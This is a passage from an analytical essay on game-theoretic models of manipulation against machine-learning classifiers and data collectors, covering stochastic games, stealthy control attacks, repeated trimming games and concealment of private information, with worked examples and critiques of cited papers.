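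Even without a budget, an algorithm with no swap regret only limits the manipulator to what a leader could earn. In the attack-or-defend game, this leaves the operator about a point worse off per round than if it led by committing to a defence rate. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders who lead in this way while learning which commitment works best. In each round, the defender publishes the probability of protecting each target, and the attackers respond. Even if the number and types of attackers change arbitrarily, the defender's total regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. However, every attacker in the model chooses the best response to the current round, so the guarantee does not cover a planner who accepts losses now to mislead the defender about which commitment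 works best.

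## What does equilibrium look like when both sides steer the model over time?

When the operator uses a no-regret algorithm or a fixed retraining rule, only the manipulator plans ahead. If the operator also plans ahead, each side must weigh an action's immediate reward against its effect on the model in later rounds. This is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, the name Lloyd Shapley used in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In *Stochastic games* (2015), Solan and Vieille credit Shapley with the first general model of a game played over time.

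### A small game in every state

Shapley's method works out what each state is worth. In a zero-sum game, let $V(s)$ be the total that the maximising player can expect from state $s$ onwards if both sides play optimally. In each state, the players face a small game whose payoffs include the value of the state that follows. If $r$ is the immediate payoff, $q(s'\mid s,a,b)$ the probability that actions $a$ and $b$ lead from $s$ to $s'$, and $\beta$ the probability that play continues for another round, then

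$$V(s)=\operatorname*{val}_{a,b}\Bigl[r(s,a,b)+\beta\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

Here "val" is the value of the small game at its equilibrium, which is often in mixed strategies. With only one player, "val" becomes an ordinary minimum or maximum, and the formula becomes the Bellman equation.

In the game of texts and links, spam gets through if the filter inspects the part the spammer has disguised. Suppose one spam message arrives per round and the operator retrains the filter after each. If a message with disguised text gets through, it spoils the retraining, and the filter lets the next message through whatever either side does. The operator then restores the filter. After each round, the game ends with probability 0.04.

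Let $V_0$ be the expected number of messages that get through from now on if the filter is working, and $V_1$ the number if it is spoiled. Then $V_1=1+0.96V_0$, and the small game with a working filter has these payoffs for the spammer:

| | Disguise text | Disguise links |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect text | $1+0.96V_1$ | $0.96V_0$ |
| Inspect links | $0.96V_0$ | $1+0.96V_0$ |

The solution is $V_0=14.58$ and $V_1=15$, which makes the four payoffs 15.4, 14, 14 and 15. The operator now inspects links with probability 0.58 instead of 0.5, because inspecting links stops the disguised text that would spoil the filter. If it kept the probability at 0.5, the spammer would disguise text every time, and about 16.55 messages would get through instead of 14.58.

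Because the unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, the usual method is to guess zero for every state, solve the small games, and use the results as the next guess. In this example, each pass reduces the largest error by at least 4 per cent. The values after $n$ passes are also the exact values of a game that stops after at most $n$ rounds.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, if a zero-sum game has finitely many states and actions and some chance of ending at every step, it has a value and both players have optimal stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. If the number of rounds is fixed, optimal strategies may also depend on how many rounds are left (*Limit value in stochastic games*).

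*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending the existence result to general-sum games with several players. The recursion is less informative in these games because a small general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the value of a state depends on which one the players expect.

A classifier's weights can take infinitely many values, so Shapley's conditions don't hold. *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs* notes that, for infinite state spaces, few results show that the average payoff converges as the game gets longer. Games with a simple enough structure can still have an exact solution.

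### A game over a model's error

As an illustration, let $w$ be the error in a single weight of a model. In each round, the manipulator pushes the error by $u$ and the defender corrects it by $v$, neither seeing the other's choice, so the error becomes $w+u-v$. The manipulator wants to maximise, and the defender to minimise, the total over all rounds of

$$w^2+v^2-cu^2.$$

The defender suffers from the error and from the effort of correcting it. The number $c$ is the price of manipulation.

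Doubling the error and both actions multiplies every payoff by four, so the value of the game should have the form $Pw^2$ for some number $P$. Shapley's recursion then becomes

$$Pw^2=\min_v\max_u\bigl[w^2+v^2-cu^2+P(w+u-v)^2\bigr].$$

Write $w'$ for the next error, $w+u-v$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $v=Pw'$ and $u=Pw'/c$. The defender's push is $c$ times as strong as the manipulator's. Substituting both into the definition of $w'$ gives

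$$w'=\frac{w}{1+P(1-1/c)},$$

and putting this back into the recursion leaves an equation for $P$ alone:

$$P=1+\frac{P}{1+P(1-1/c)}.$$

For $c=4$, the solution is $P=1.758$. The manipulator pushes by $0.190w$, the defender corrects by $0.758w$, and the error shrinks to $0.431w$ each round. The manipulator slows the correction, but the error still shrinks towards zero. Working backwards from a last round quickly gives almost the same $P$: 1 with one round left, 1.571 with two, 1.721 with three and 1.751 with four.

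A defender who ignored the manipulator and solved the one-sided control problem would correct by $0.618w$ instead. The table shows the defender's total loss under each rule, as a multiple of the squared starting error.

| Defender's rule | Nobody manipulates | Manipulator gives its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by $0.618w$ | 1.618 | 1.921 |
| Correct by $0.758w$ | 1.673 | 1.758 |

Against the weaker correction, the manipulator nearly doubles its push, to $0.353w$, and the error shrinks only to $0.735w$ each round. The equilibrium rule limits this, but it takes slightly more effort than necessary when nobody is manipulating.

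### When manipulation is too cheap

Setting the derivatives to zero finds the manipulator's best push only if the total payoff eventually falls as the push grows. A push of size $u$ subtracts $cu^2$ from the current payoff and adds about $Pu^2$ to later payoffs, so $P$ must be less than $c$. The two are equal at $c=2$, so the condition holds only when $c>2$.

When the manipulator's penalty is 1.5 times the square of its push, the two-round game has a finite value, $1.75w^2$, but the three-round game does not. A very large push in the first round adds about 1.75 times its square to the value of the remaining two rounds. This exceeds the penalty, so the manipulator's net gain grows without limit as it pushes harder. The defender cannot cancel the push in advance, because the manipulator can choose its direction by tossing a coin.

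When the penalty weight on the manipulator's push is exactly 2, the long-run game still has a finite value, $2w^2$, but the defender has to correct the whole error every round, and the manipulator no longer has a single best push. Below 2, the game has no finite value.

Real manipulators cannot make unlimited alterations. Capping $u$ would keep the total finite over any fixed number of rounds, but at a price below 2 the total would still grow without bound as play continued. In this model, when the price of manipulation is very low, an operator does better to raise it, for instance by checking where data come from, than to look for a cleverer rule for correcting the model.

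### Feedback strategies and fixed plans

The rule "correct by $0.758w$" is a feedback strategy because it depends on the current state, as do the rules that dynamic programming gives a single planner. If the error starts at 1 and both sides play the equilibrium, the defender's corrections are 0.758, 0.327, 0.141 and so on. The defender could instead write down this list in advance and follow it without looking at the error again.

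If the manipulator does nothing, the listed corrections add up to 1.333, so they overshoot and leave a permanent error of −0.333. The feedback rule shrinks the error to 24 per cent of its previous size each round.

Over an unlimited number of rounds, no list of actions fixed in advance protects the defender, however large the penalty on manipulation. The manipulator can make one push that leaves a permanent error, after which the total of $w^2$ grows forever. The finite value at $c=4$ therefore depends on the defender observing and reacting to the error. For a classifier, this means measuring the model's actual errors during retraining instead of relying on a schedule set before the attack.

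### The same game in continuous time

If both sides act continuously, a differential equation replaces the recursion. Let the state change at the rate $f(w,u,v)$ and let payoffs build up at the rate $g(w,u,v)$. Over a short time, the value of the current state must equal the payoff collected plus the value of the state reached. Taking shorter and shorter intervals leads to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

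$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=\min_v\max_u\bigl[g(w,u,v)+\nabla V\cdot f(w,u,v)\bigr].$$

Isaacs refers to Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician who studied pursuit games, such as a missile chasing an aircraft, in the 1950s. The term $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which the players' actions raise or lower $V$ by moving the state. The equation describes a single game value only if taking the minimum and the maximum in the opposite order gives the same result. This holds in the example because $u$ and $v$ appear in separate terms. In other games, $V$ often has kinks where its derivative does not exist, and mathematicians then use a weaker kind of solution called a viscosity solution.

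For the error game, $f=u-v$ and $g=w^2+v^2-cu^2$. Trying $V=Pw^2$ again gives

$$P=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/c}},$$

or 1.155 for $c=4$. The defender now corrects at the rate $1.155w$ and the manipulator pushes at the rate $0.289w$.

The value is finite for any price above 1, compared with 2 in the version with rounds. The difference comes from the defender's reaction time. With a time $h$ between moves, and $u$ and $v$ as rates of change, the limit is

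$$c>1+h^2.$$

Halving the interval from 1 to ½ lowers the limit from 2 to 1.25. A defender who reacts sooner can therefore withstand manipulation that carries a lower penalty, because each push does less damage before the next correction. When the penalty is 1 or below, the manipulator is penalized no more for pushing the error than the defender is for pushing back, and the defender cannot react fast enough to withstand it.

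### What the example leaves out

The exact solution relies on linear error dynamics and quadratic payoffs. In *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie (2016) describe quadratic games as approximations to games with nonlinear costs, but their analysis covers games in which each side chooses once. A quadratic approximation is good only near the point where it is made, and a neural network under attack may move far from that point.

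Large models are also difficult to handle, because $P$ becomes a table with a row and a column for each weight. A model with a thousand weights needs about half a million different entries. Alpcan and colleagues write that players with thousands of variables may not be able to work out even their own payoffs, and suggest solving a smaller game in which each player chooses among random combinations of its variables. For models too large for any of these methods, researchers use programs that learn strategies by trial and error.

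In the example, both sides also see the error exactly. An operator usually has to estimate it from a sample of labelled data, some of which the manipulator may have altered. With one planner, a linear system and Gaussian noise, the separation principle applies, so the planner can estimate the state first and then act as if the estimate were correct. With two planners, what each can infer from the data depends on the other's strategy, which makes estimation and planning harder to separate.

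The two sides may also know different things. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study this in computer networks, where a defender places detectors and an intruder moves from machine to machine towards a target. They solve the game for an intruder who knows where the detectors are, one who has only probabilistic beliefs about their locations and one who knows nothing about them. In tests on maps of the weaknesses in three real systems, hiding the detectors helped the defender. Part of this benefit arises because they rule out random placement, which they consider hard for network staff to carry out. With an optimal random placement, the defender would lose nothing if the intruder learned the probabilities, as with the published coin toss in the game of texts and links.

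### A defender with deceived sensors

Two recent studies in control engineering deal directly with hidden states and unequal information. They concern physical systems, such as vehicles, and neither tests a classifier. As in the classifier game, though, someone tampers with the data that an automatic system uses to make decisions.

In *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha consider a defender that does not know the equations of the system it controls but has a recording of how the system behaved before any attack. If the system is linear and the recording is varied enough, every possible future path is a weighted combination of stretches of the recording. The defender chooses the weights so that the system follows a target path with little control effort.

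The attacker alters the sensor readings that the defender uses to work out the starting state, and may alter the control signals too. The attacker also knows the natural disturbance to the system, while the defender knows only an upper limit on its size. If the data do not fit any disturbance within that limit, the defender detects the attack and wins. To avoid detection, the attacker therefore exploits the gap between the actual disturbance and the limit.

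Bhowmik and colleagues point out that the two sides solve different problems because they know different things, so their choices do not form a saddle point, the zero-sum form of a Nash equilibrium. The defender plays against an imagined attacker who chooses both the worst attack and the worst disturbance. The paper proves sufficient conditions for this imagined game to have a strict local saddle point, where a small change by either side makes that side worse off. One condition is that disturbances cannot completely mask an attack. The defender's plan at the saddle point guards against any attack the model allows. Another theorem gives conditions under which this plan and the real attacker's best response form a local Nash equilibrium.

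These results apply to plans fixed in advance over a limited period. An engineer could replan at every step, but the theorems do not cover the resulting feedback strategy. They also do not rule out better strategies far from the equilibrium.

The rest of the evidence is a simulation of one simple system, an object whose position the defender controls by accelerating it. The attacker could push the object further off course when the actual disturbance was near zero than when it was at the limit, which fits the idea that a small disturbance lets the attacker hide more. However, the two runs also differed in how many readings the attacker could alter, so the disturbance may not explain the whole difference. The operator of a classifier faces a similar risk if its tolerance for unusual data is much wider than the data's ordinary variation.

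### Attacks that grow from round to round

Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, start from an attacker who plans against an unsuspecting defender. The defender sees only noisy readings of a linear system, estimates its state and applies the best control for that estimate. The attacker can push the system directly, by $\rho_t$ at time $t$, and can also bias the readings. It minimises

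$$S-\lambda D+\frac12\int_0^T\rho_t^{\top}M_t\,\rho_t\,dt,$$

where $D$ is the defender's loss, $S$ measures how much evidence of tampering the readings contain on average, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values damage over secrecy. The matrix $M_t$ is the price of pushing the system.

Zhou and Hu prove formulas for the best attack, both for an attacker who fixes everything in advance and for one who adapts the push to the readings. The adaptive attacker must still fix the bias in the readings in advance. Otherwise it would alter the information its later decisions depend on, and the separation principle would fail.

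Their results share a weakness with the error game. If there is no penalty for pushing the system, the attacker's problem has no solution. Even with a positive penalty, the proofs guarantee a solution only over a short enough period, and for the attack fixed in advance, that period gets shorter as $\lambda$ rises. Similarly, with a penalty of 1.5, the error game had a finite value over two rounds but not over three.

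In simulations, the optimal attacks did more damage than random or wave-shaped ones and were harder to detect. In a one-dimensional test, the adaptive attack did more damage than the one fixed in advance.

The defender responds to the attacker only in a final simulation. In each round, it learns exactly what the last attack was and replans on the assumption that the same attack will continue. The attacker then computes a new best attack. The attacks and the defender's loss grew in every round, with no sign of settling. Zhou and Hu suggest that the contest may never reach a stable equilibrium, but they don't prove this. The simulation also ran for 0.5 units of time, while their theorem, with the same parameters, guarantees a solution only up to about 0.16. That bound is conservative, so a solution may well exist for longer periods.

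The attacks could have grown even if an equilibrium exists, because each side was responding to the other's previous plan and not anticipating the next one. This can happen in the error game. If the game lasts two rounds, the error starts at 1 and the penalty on manipulation is 1.1, there is an equilibrium with a push of 0.833 and a correction of 0.917. But if the two sides take turns choosing their best response, starting from no manipulation, the defender corrects by 0.5 and the manipulator responds with a push of 5. The manipulator's next two pushes are −20 and 105.

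## Do repeated rounds lead to restraint, concealment or escalation?

In a repeated game, the players face the same actions and payoffs in every round, and only their memory of earlier rounds carries over. For example, if an operator restores a model from a clean copy every night, today's manipulation does no damage tomorrow, but both players still remember it. Each player can therefore base its action on what the other did before, which makes threats possible.

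### A threat in a data-collection game

*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who gathers a new batch of numerical data in each round. Most values come from honest users, but a manipulator controls some accounts and submits false values to distort the result. The collector defends against this by trimming, or discarding every value above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more false values but also more honest ones. The manipulator can see on a public board which data the collector kept.

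Each side can play soft or hard. A soft manipulator submits moderately high values and a hard one submits extreme values. A soft collector trims only the most extreme values, while a hard one trims until discarding more honest data would do as much harm as the false values. Let $\underline P$ and $\overline P$ be the damage from soft and hard manipulation, and $\underline T$ and $\overline T$ the accuracy lost through soft and hard trimming. Fu and colleagues assume that $\overline P>\overline T$, that both are much larger than $\underline P$, and that $\underline P>\underline T>0$. The table gives the collector's payoff first, with an example in brackets for $\underline P=2$, $\overline P=10$, $\underline T=1$ and $\overline T=6$.

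| | Soft manipulator | Hard manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Soft collector | $-\underline P-\underline T,\ \underline P$ (−3, 2) | $-\overline P-\underline T,\ \overline P$ (−11, 10) |
| Hard collector | $-\overline T,\ 0$ (−6, 0) | $-\overline T,\ 0$ (−6, 0) |

These payoffs follow the paper's definitions. Its printed table reverses the sign of $\overline P$ in the top right cell. With that sign, extreme values would harm the manipulator, so no threat would be needed to prevent them.

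In a single round, the manipulator plays hard against a soft collector because that gets it 10, while playing soft gets it 2. The collector expects this and trims hard, so the collector gets −6 and the manipulator gets 0. Both would do better under mutual restraint, with payoffs of −3 and 2. Fu and colleagues compare the game to the prisoner's dilemma, but here only the manipulator is tempted to break an agreement, because a collector who faces a soft manipulator does best by trimming softly.

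Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely and the collector announces that it will trim softly until it sees extreme values, and then trim hard forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let $d$ be the discount factor for later payoffs. A manipulator who always plays soft earns $2/(1-d)$, while one who plays hard earns 10 once and nothing afterwards. With $d=0.9$, playing soft earns 20, so the manipulator complies. With $d=0.7$, it earns only 6.7, so the manipulator plays hard and takes the 10. The threat is enough to deter hard play if $d$ is at least 0.8.

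The manipulator also has to believe the threat. The threat is credible because once both sides play hard, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the collector loses nothing by carrying it out.

### Why a known last round undoes restraint

If both sides know that the game will last exactly 20 rounds, the threat fails. In round 20 there are no later rounds to influence, so the players act as they would in a single-round game, and the collector trims hard. In round 19, both know that round 20 will go this way whatever they do, so restraint again gains them nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over the 20 rounds, the manipulator therefore gets 0 and the collector −120, whereas restraint would have given them 40 and −60.

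This argument holds only if every equilibrium of the single round gives the same payoffs, as is the case here. If the equilibria have different payoffs, the players can use the last round to reward or punish earlier behaviour. For example, users who play Pawlick and Zhu's 2017 game at the end of a longer game can promise to play the equilibrium without noise if everyone has behaved well, and threaten to play the one in which everyone adds the maximum noise if not.

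Not knowing which round is last also restores the threat. If another round follows with probability 0.9, the players weight its payoffs by 0.9, as they would with a discount factor of 0.9. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend that the collector gather data continuously and set no final round.

A little doubt about the other player's payoffs can sustain restraint even when the game has a fixed end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, consider long but finite games in which the players almost certainly have the single-round payoffs but might have others. For example, a manipulator might suspect that the collector will follow its announced rule until the last round, even when doing so no longer benefits it. Testing this suspicion early would put the gains from many later rounds at risk.

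### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs threats of this kind can support. Each player can secure a certain payoff in a round whatever the other does. In the trimming game, this is −6 for the collector, who can always trim hard, and 0 for the manipulator. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give both players more than these amounts can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a strong version, in which the players would be willing to carry out every threat if the occasion arose.

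Mutual restraint satisfies the condition, but so do many other arrangements. The manipulator could insist on submitting extreme values in every third round and threaten to do so in every round if the collector ever trims hard. The collector would then average −5.67, barely better than the −6 it would get by always trimming hard, and the manipulator would average 4.67. A discount factor of 0.9 is enough to keep both sides to this arrangement. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to play hard in every round, however patient they are.

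Repeated rounds can therefore lead to restraint, but won't necessarily. An operator that wants the better outcome needs some way to settle which equilibrium the two sides will play, such as publishing its rule before the first round.

The players must also be able to tell when someone has broken the arrangement. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) studies players who see only a noisy public result, such as the overall quality of a batch of data. Its main condition is that the players can behave in a way that makes one player's deviation affect the result differently from another's. When many people contribute data and a fall in quality could equally have come from any of them, nobody knows whom to punish.

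### How much can the collector concede?

Noise is a particular problem when honest users obfuscate their data, because a batch can then look manipulated just by chance. Fu and colleagues propose two rules for the collector.

One of the collector's strategies is called tit-for-tat, but it is really a grim trigger. The collector trims softly until the measured quality fails a test that includes some allowance for chance, and trims hard from then on, even if the opponent returns to restraint. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so the collector would go back to trimming softly as soon as the opponent showed restraint.

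To keep noise from triggering the punishment, the collector accepts a gain of $g-\delta$ per round instead of $g$. The model treats the two sides as symmetrical, so a manipulator who complies also earns $g-\delta$. One who defects earns the full $g$, passes the test with probability $p$ and earns nothing after failing it. Complying is better if

$$\frac{g-\delta}{1-d}>\frac{g}{1-dp},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta<\frac{d(1-p)}{1-dp}\,g.$$

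With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% chance that defection goes undetected, the collector can concede up to 0.82 of the per-round gain. The limit falls to 0.47 if that chance is 90%, and to zero if defection always goes undetected.

The condition assumes that a manipulator that complies never fails the test. If a compliant manipulator fails by chance in one round out of ten, the limit in the first case drops from 0.82 to 0.65. Even rare false alarms eventually end the arrangement. If they occur in 2 per cent of rounds, the chance of reaching round 100 without one is 13 per cent.

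The symmetry is also doubtful because it makes defection worth only $\delta$ more per round than compliance, whereas in the payoff table the manipulator earns 10 by defecting and 2 by complying. With those payoffs and the same discount factor, compliance is worth 20 in total. Defection is worth 18.2 if it passes the quality test half the time and 21.7 if it passes 60 per cent of the time, so a slightly less accurate test would end the manipulator's restraint.

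### The elastic rule

The other rule, which Fu and colleagues call elastic, replaces permanent punishment with small adjustments. Positions are percentiles of the data. Let $t_i$ and $a_i$ be the trimming and injection positions in round $i$, measured in percentage points above a reference threshold. In the simulations, they follow

$$t_{i+1}=k\,(a_i-1),\qquad a_{i+1}=-3+k\,t_i,$$

where $k$ sets how strongly each side reacts to the other. With $k=0.5$, play goes as follows:

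| Round | Trimming position | Injection position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −2.75 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −4.38 |
| 5 | −2.69 | −4 |
| Limit | −2.67 | −4.33 |

If the reference threshold is the 90th percentile, the collector ends up trimming values above about the 87th percentile, and the manipulator ends up injecting false values at about the 86th. The false values survive trimming, but they are less extreme than if they were injected just below the reference threshold.

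The positions converge because each side reacts to only part of the other's move. Every round halves the remaining distance from the limit, apart from some alternation between the two sides. With $k=1$, each side would follow the other completely, and both positions would keep falling by four points every two rounds. The same kind of escalation occurred when the two players in the error game took turns choosing their best responses.

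The rule does not work as a penalty, although Fu and colleagues describe it as punishing defection in the next round. In the formula, a higher injection position leads to a higher trimming position, which means softer treatment, so a manipulator who holds back meets harder trimming.

The limit is not an equilibrium either, because the manipulator can do better by departing from its script. If it always injects values 1.1 points below the reference threshold, the collector's position settles at 1.05 points below, so the false values narrowly avoid removal. They are also more than 3 points higher than under the script, so they distort the result more.

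### Results with scripted manipulators

Fu and colleagues compared both rules with three simpler schemes. In one, the collector does nothing and the manipulator injects at the 99th percentile. In the other two, the collector uses a fixed threshold. The manipulator injects at random above the 90th percentile in one of these and always just below the threshold in the other. Each game in the main comparison lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

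One test trained a support vector machine on a dataset of 600 items, with an attack ratio of 0.4. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Scheme | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 96.8% |
| No defence | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, random injection | 95.1% |
| Fixed threshold, injection just below it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, $k=0.1$ | 95.6% |
| Elastic, $k=0.5$ | 95.7% |

The proposed rules did better than the comparison schemes, but the differences are small. The attack lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points when there was no defence, and the weaker elastic rule recovered a tenth of a point, which is less than one of the 600 items. The paper gives no margins of error.

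In a separate test that grouped unlabelled data into clusters, doing nothing worked best when very few values were false, because trimming then removed mostly honest data. The proposed rules did clearly better when false values were common. In another test, on more than a million New York taxi records to which users had added privacy noise, trimming gave a smaller error than an existing filter at every noise level.

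These experiments measure how well certain trimming positions work against certain injection positions. They don't show that threats restrain a manipulator, because the simulated manipulators follow scripts. In the main comparison, the researchers also assumed that tit-for-tat's punishment would never begin. Testing the threat would require a manipulator who chooses freely and gains from defecting.

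Fu and colleagues also tested manipulators who mixed two positions, injecting at the 99th percentile with some probability and at the 90th otherwise. They conclude that a manipulator who always uses the 99th, which they treat as equilibrium play, does better than one who deviates. But the measure they report, the share of false values in the data the collector kept, was lower for the supposed equilibrium than for a manipulator who always used the 90th percentile. The shares were 18 and 23 per cent under tit-for-tat, and 14 and 23 per cent under the elastic rule. These figures do not support the conclusion, though it could still be right because an extreme value does more damage than a moderate one.

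The paper's figures for the cost of the elastic rule also seem to have their labels swapped. The cost is the distance between the soft trimming position and the false values, averaged over the rounds. Multiplying the figures for 50 rounds by 50 gives 3.04 points under the label $k=0.5$ and 4.33 under $k=0.1$, but the formulas put the injection 4.33 points below the reference threshold for $k=0.5$ and 3.04 below it for $k=0.1$. If the labels are swapped, the stronger reaction has the higher cost, whereas the paper concludes that it has the lower one.

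### A law of motion borrowed from physics

Fu and colleagues justify the elastic rule with an argument from mechanics. The principle of least action states that a physical system follows the path that makes its action stationary, which in simple cases means as small as possible. The action is the total, over time, of a quantity called the Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues treat the accumulated payoffs of the manipulator, $u_a$, and the collector, $u_c$, as the positions of two objects, and the round number $r$ as time.

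They state as an axiom that the game obeys this principle, which does not follow from the players' incentives. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, and there is generally no single quantity that both are trying to make stationary. An ordinary derivation would work out the path from each side's best response.

The mathematics that follows also contains an error. For the elastic rule, the printed Lagrangian is

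$$\mathcal L=m_a\dot u_a^2+m_c\dot u_c^2+\tfrac k2(u_a-u_c)^2,$$

where a dot means the rate of change per round, and $m_a$ and $m_c$ are positive constants that play the part of masses. The Euler-Lagrange equation, which gives the path from the Lagrangian, is

$$\frac{d}{dr}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\dot u}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial u}.$$

Applying it to each side in turn gives

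$$2m_a\ddot u_a=k(u_a-u_c),\qquad 2m_c\ddot u_c=-k(u_a-u_c).$$

If the manipulator is ahead, its payoff speeds up and the collector's slows down, so the gap widens. If $x$ is the gap $u_a-u_c$ and both masses are 1, the two equations combine into $\ddot x=kx$, whose solutions generally grow exponentially. With $k=0.5$, the gap would eventually double about once per round.

Fu and colleagues conclude instead that the payoffs oscillate, like two masses joined by a spring. For a spring, the last term of the Lagrangian must have a minus sign, which would give $\ddot x=-kx$ and a cycle of about nine rounds. The paper's equations of motion don't follow from the Lagrangian with either sign. In those equations, both sides accelerate in the same direction, so with equal masses the gap between them would change at a constant rate and not oscillate.

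The simulated rules settle down, which neither a frictionless spring nor an exponentially growing gap would do. The derivation therefore does not support the elastic rule, and the simulations are the only basis for judging it. Whether repeated adjustment converges, cycles or escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. This was also true when the lender retrained on manipulated data and when the attacks in Zhou and Hu's simulation grew from round to round.

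### When should a manipulator use a secret?

In the trimming game, both players know all the payoffs. However, a manipulator often knows something the classifier's operator does not, such as which kind of disguise currently works. Using that knowledge brings an immediate gain but may reveal it to the operator.

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed a theory of this trade-off between 1965 and 1968, while studying arms-control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects the original papers, and Renault's (2018) encyclopedia article of the same name sets out the main results. In the standard model, chance picks one of several zero-sum games, and only one player learns which. The two then play that game repeatedly and see each other's actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs.

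A variant of the game of texts and links can illustrate this. Suppose that only one kind of disguise works, each kind is equally likely to be the one, and only the spammer knows which. The spammer earns 1 if it uses the disguise that works and the filter inspects that part, and 0 otherwise. These are the two possible games, with the spammer's choice in the rows and the filter's in the columns:

$$G_{\text{text}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_{\text{links}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

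In a single round, the spammer should use the disguise that works. The operator does not know which part to inspect and inspects the disguised part half the time, so the spammer earns 0.5 on average. But if the spammer does this in the first of many rounds, its choice reveals which disguise works. The operator then always inspects the undisguised part, and the spammer earns nothing in later rounds.

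The spammer can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin to choose its disguise in every round. Half its messages then use the disguise that works, and the filter inspects the disguised part half the time, so the spammer earns 0.25 per round. Over ten rounds, concealment earns 2.5 and immediate use earns 0.5. If both sides know that the tenth round is the last, the spammer can earn 2.75 by tossing a coin for nine rounds and using what it knows in the tenth. Renault shows that in the indefinitely repeated game, no strategy can guarantee the spammer more than 0.25 per round.

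Sometimes the spammer does best by fully revealing what it knows. Suppose all the signs are reversed, so that the spammer loses 1 if it uses one kind of disguise and the filter inspects that part, while the other kind is harmless. A spammer who ignores its knowledge of which disguise is harmless loses 0.25 per round, but one who always uses the harmless disguise loses nothing. The operator soon learns which disguise is harmful, but can't benefit from this because the spammer never uses that disguise.

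### The rule behind both results

A single rule covers both cases. Let $p$ be the operator's current estimate of the probability that the first game is the real one. If the spammer reveals nothing, the two sides in effect play the average of the two games, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. Call the value of this average game $u(p)$. In the first case

$$u(p)=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 at $p=½$ and falls to 0 when the operator is certain. With the signs reversed, $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 in the middle and 0 at both ends.

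By letting its first action depend partly on the secret, the informed player can move the operator's estimate $p$ to several different values, as long as they average out to the starting one. It then reveals nothing more and earns the average of $u$ at those values. The most it can earn this way is the height, at the starting value of $p$, of the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below $u$. This curve, called the concavification of $u$, has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that this maximum is the value of the repeated game.

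The graph of $p(1-p)$ is a hill, so the string lies along it and the spammer gains nothing by moving the estimate. The graph of $-p(1-p)$ is a valley, so the string runs straight across from one end to the other. To reach that height, the spammer must move the estimate to 0 or 1, which means disclosing everything.

The operator can hold the spammer to this value because a well-informed estimate changes by zero on average, and its expected squared changes over the whole game add up to at most $p(1-p)$. A long game therefore has few rounds in which the spammer's actions reveal much, and in the other rounds the spammer can earn little more than $u$. In the first example, the spammer's average payoff per round exceeds 0.25 by at most $1/\sqrt T$ in a game of $T$ rounds, or by at most 0.1 when $T = 100$.

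Sometimes the best strategy is to disclose part of a secret. One of Renault's examples gives the operator three choices:

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the informed player discloses everything, the operator chooses the middle column in $a$ or the left column in $b$, and the informed player gets 0. If it discloses nothing, it also gets 0, because the operator can choose the right-hand column, whose payoffs average to zero across the two games. It does better by picking a row at the start and keeping to it, choosing the top row with probability ¾ in game $a$ and ¼ in game $b$. When the operator sees the top row, it concludes that the game is $a$ with probability ¾. The informed player's average payoff from the top row is then 3, 1 or 1, depending on the column, so it gets at least 1 per round on average. The bottom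 row works the same way.

### How well do people conceal?

In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) had people play zero-sum games of this type in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, private information was worth less in games with more rounds, and its value stayed between the values for an indefinitely repeated game and a single round. Players used their information almost fully when that was the best strategy, and used it less in longer games. However, Jacquemet and Koessler reported in a 2011 version of the paper that players could not ignore their information completely when they would have done best to do so. An operator may therefore learn more from a real manipulator than the theory suggests.

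The model leaves out two things that matter for a classifier. One is that an operator often finds out later which messages got through, for instance from users' complaints. In the first example, a single confirmed success would reveal the secret even if the spammer tossed a coin. The other is that secrets go out of date. When the operator replaces its detectors, the disguise that worked may stop working, and what the operator has learned loses its value.

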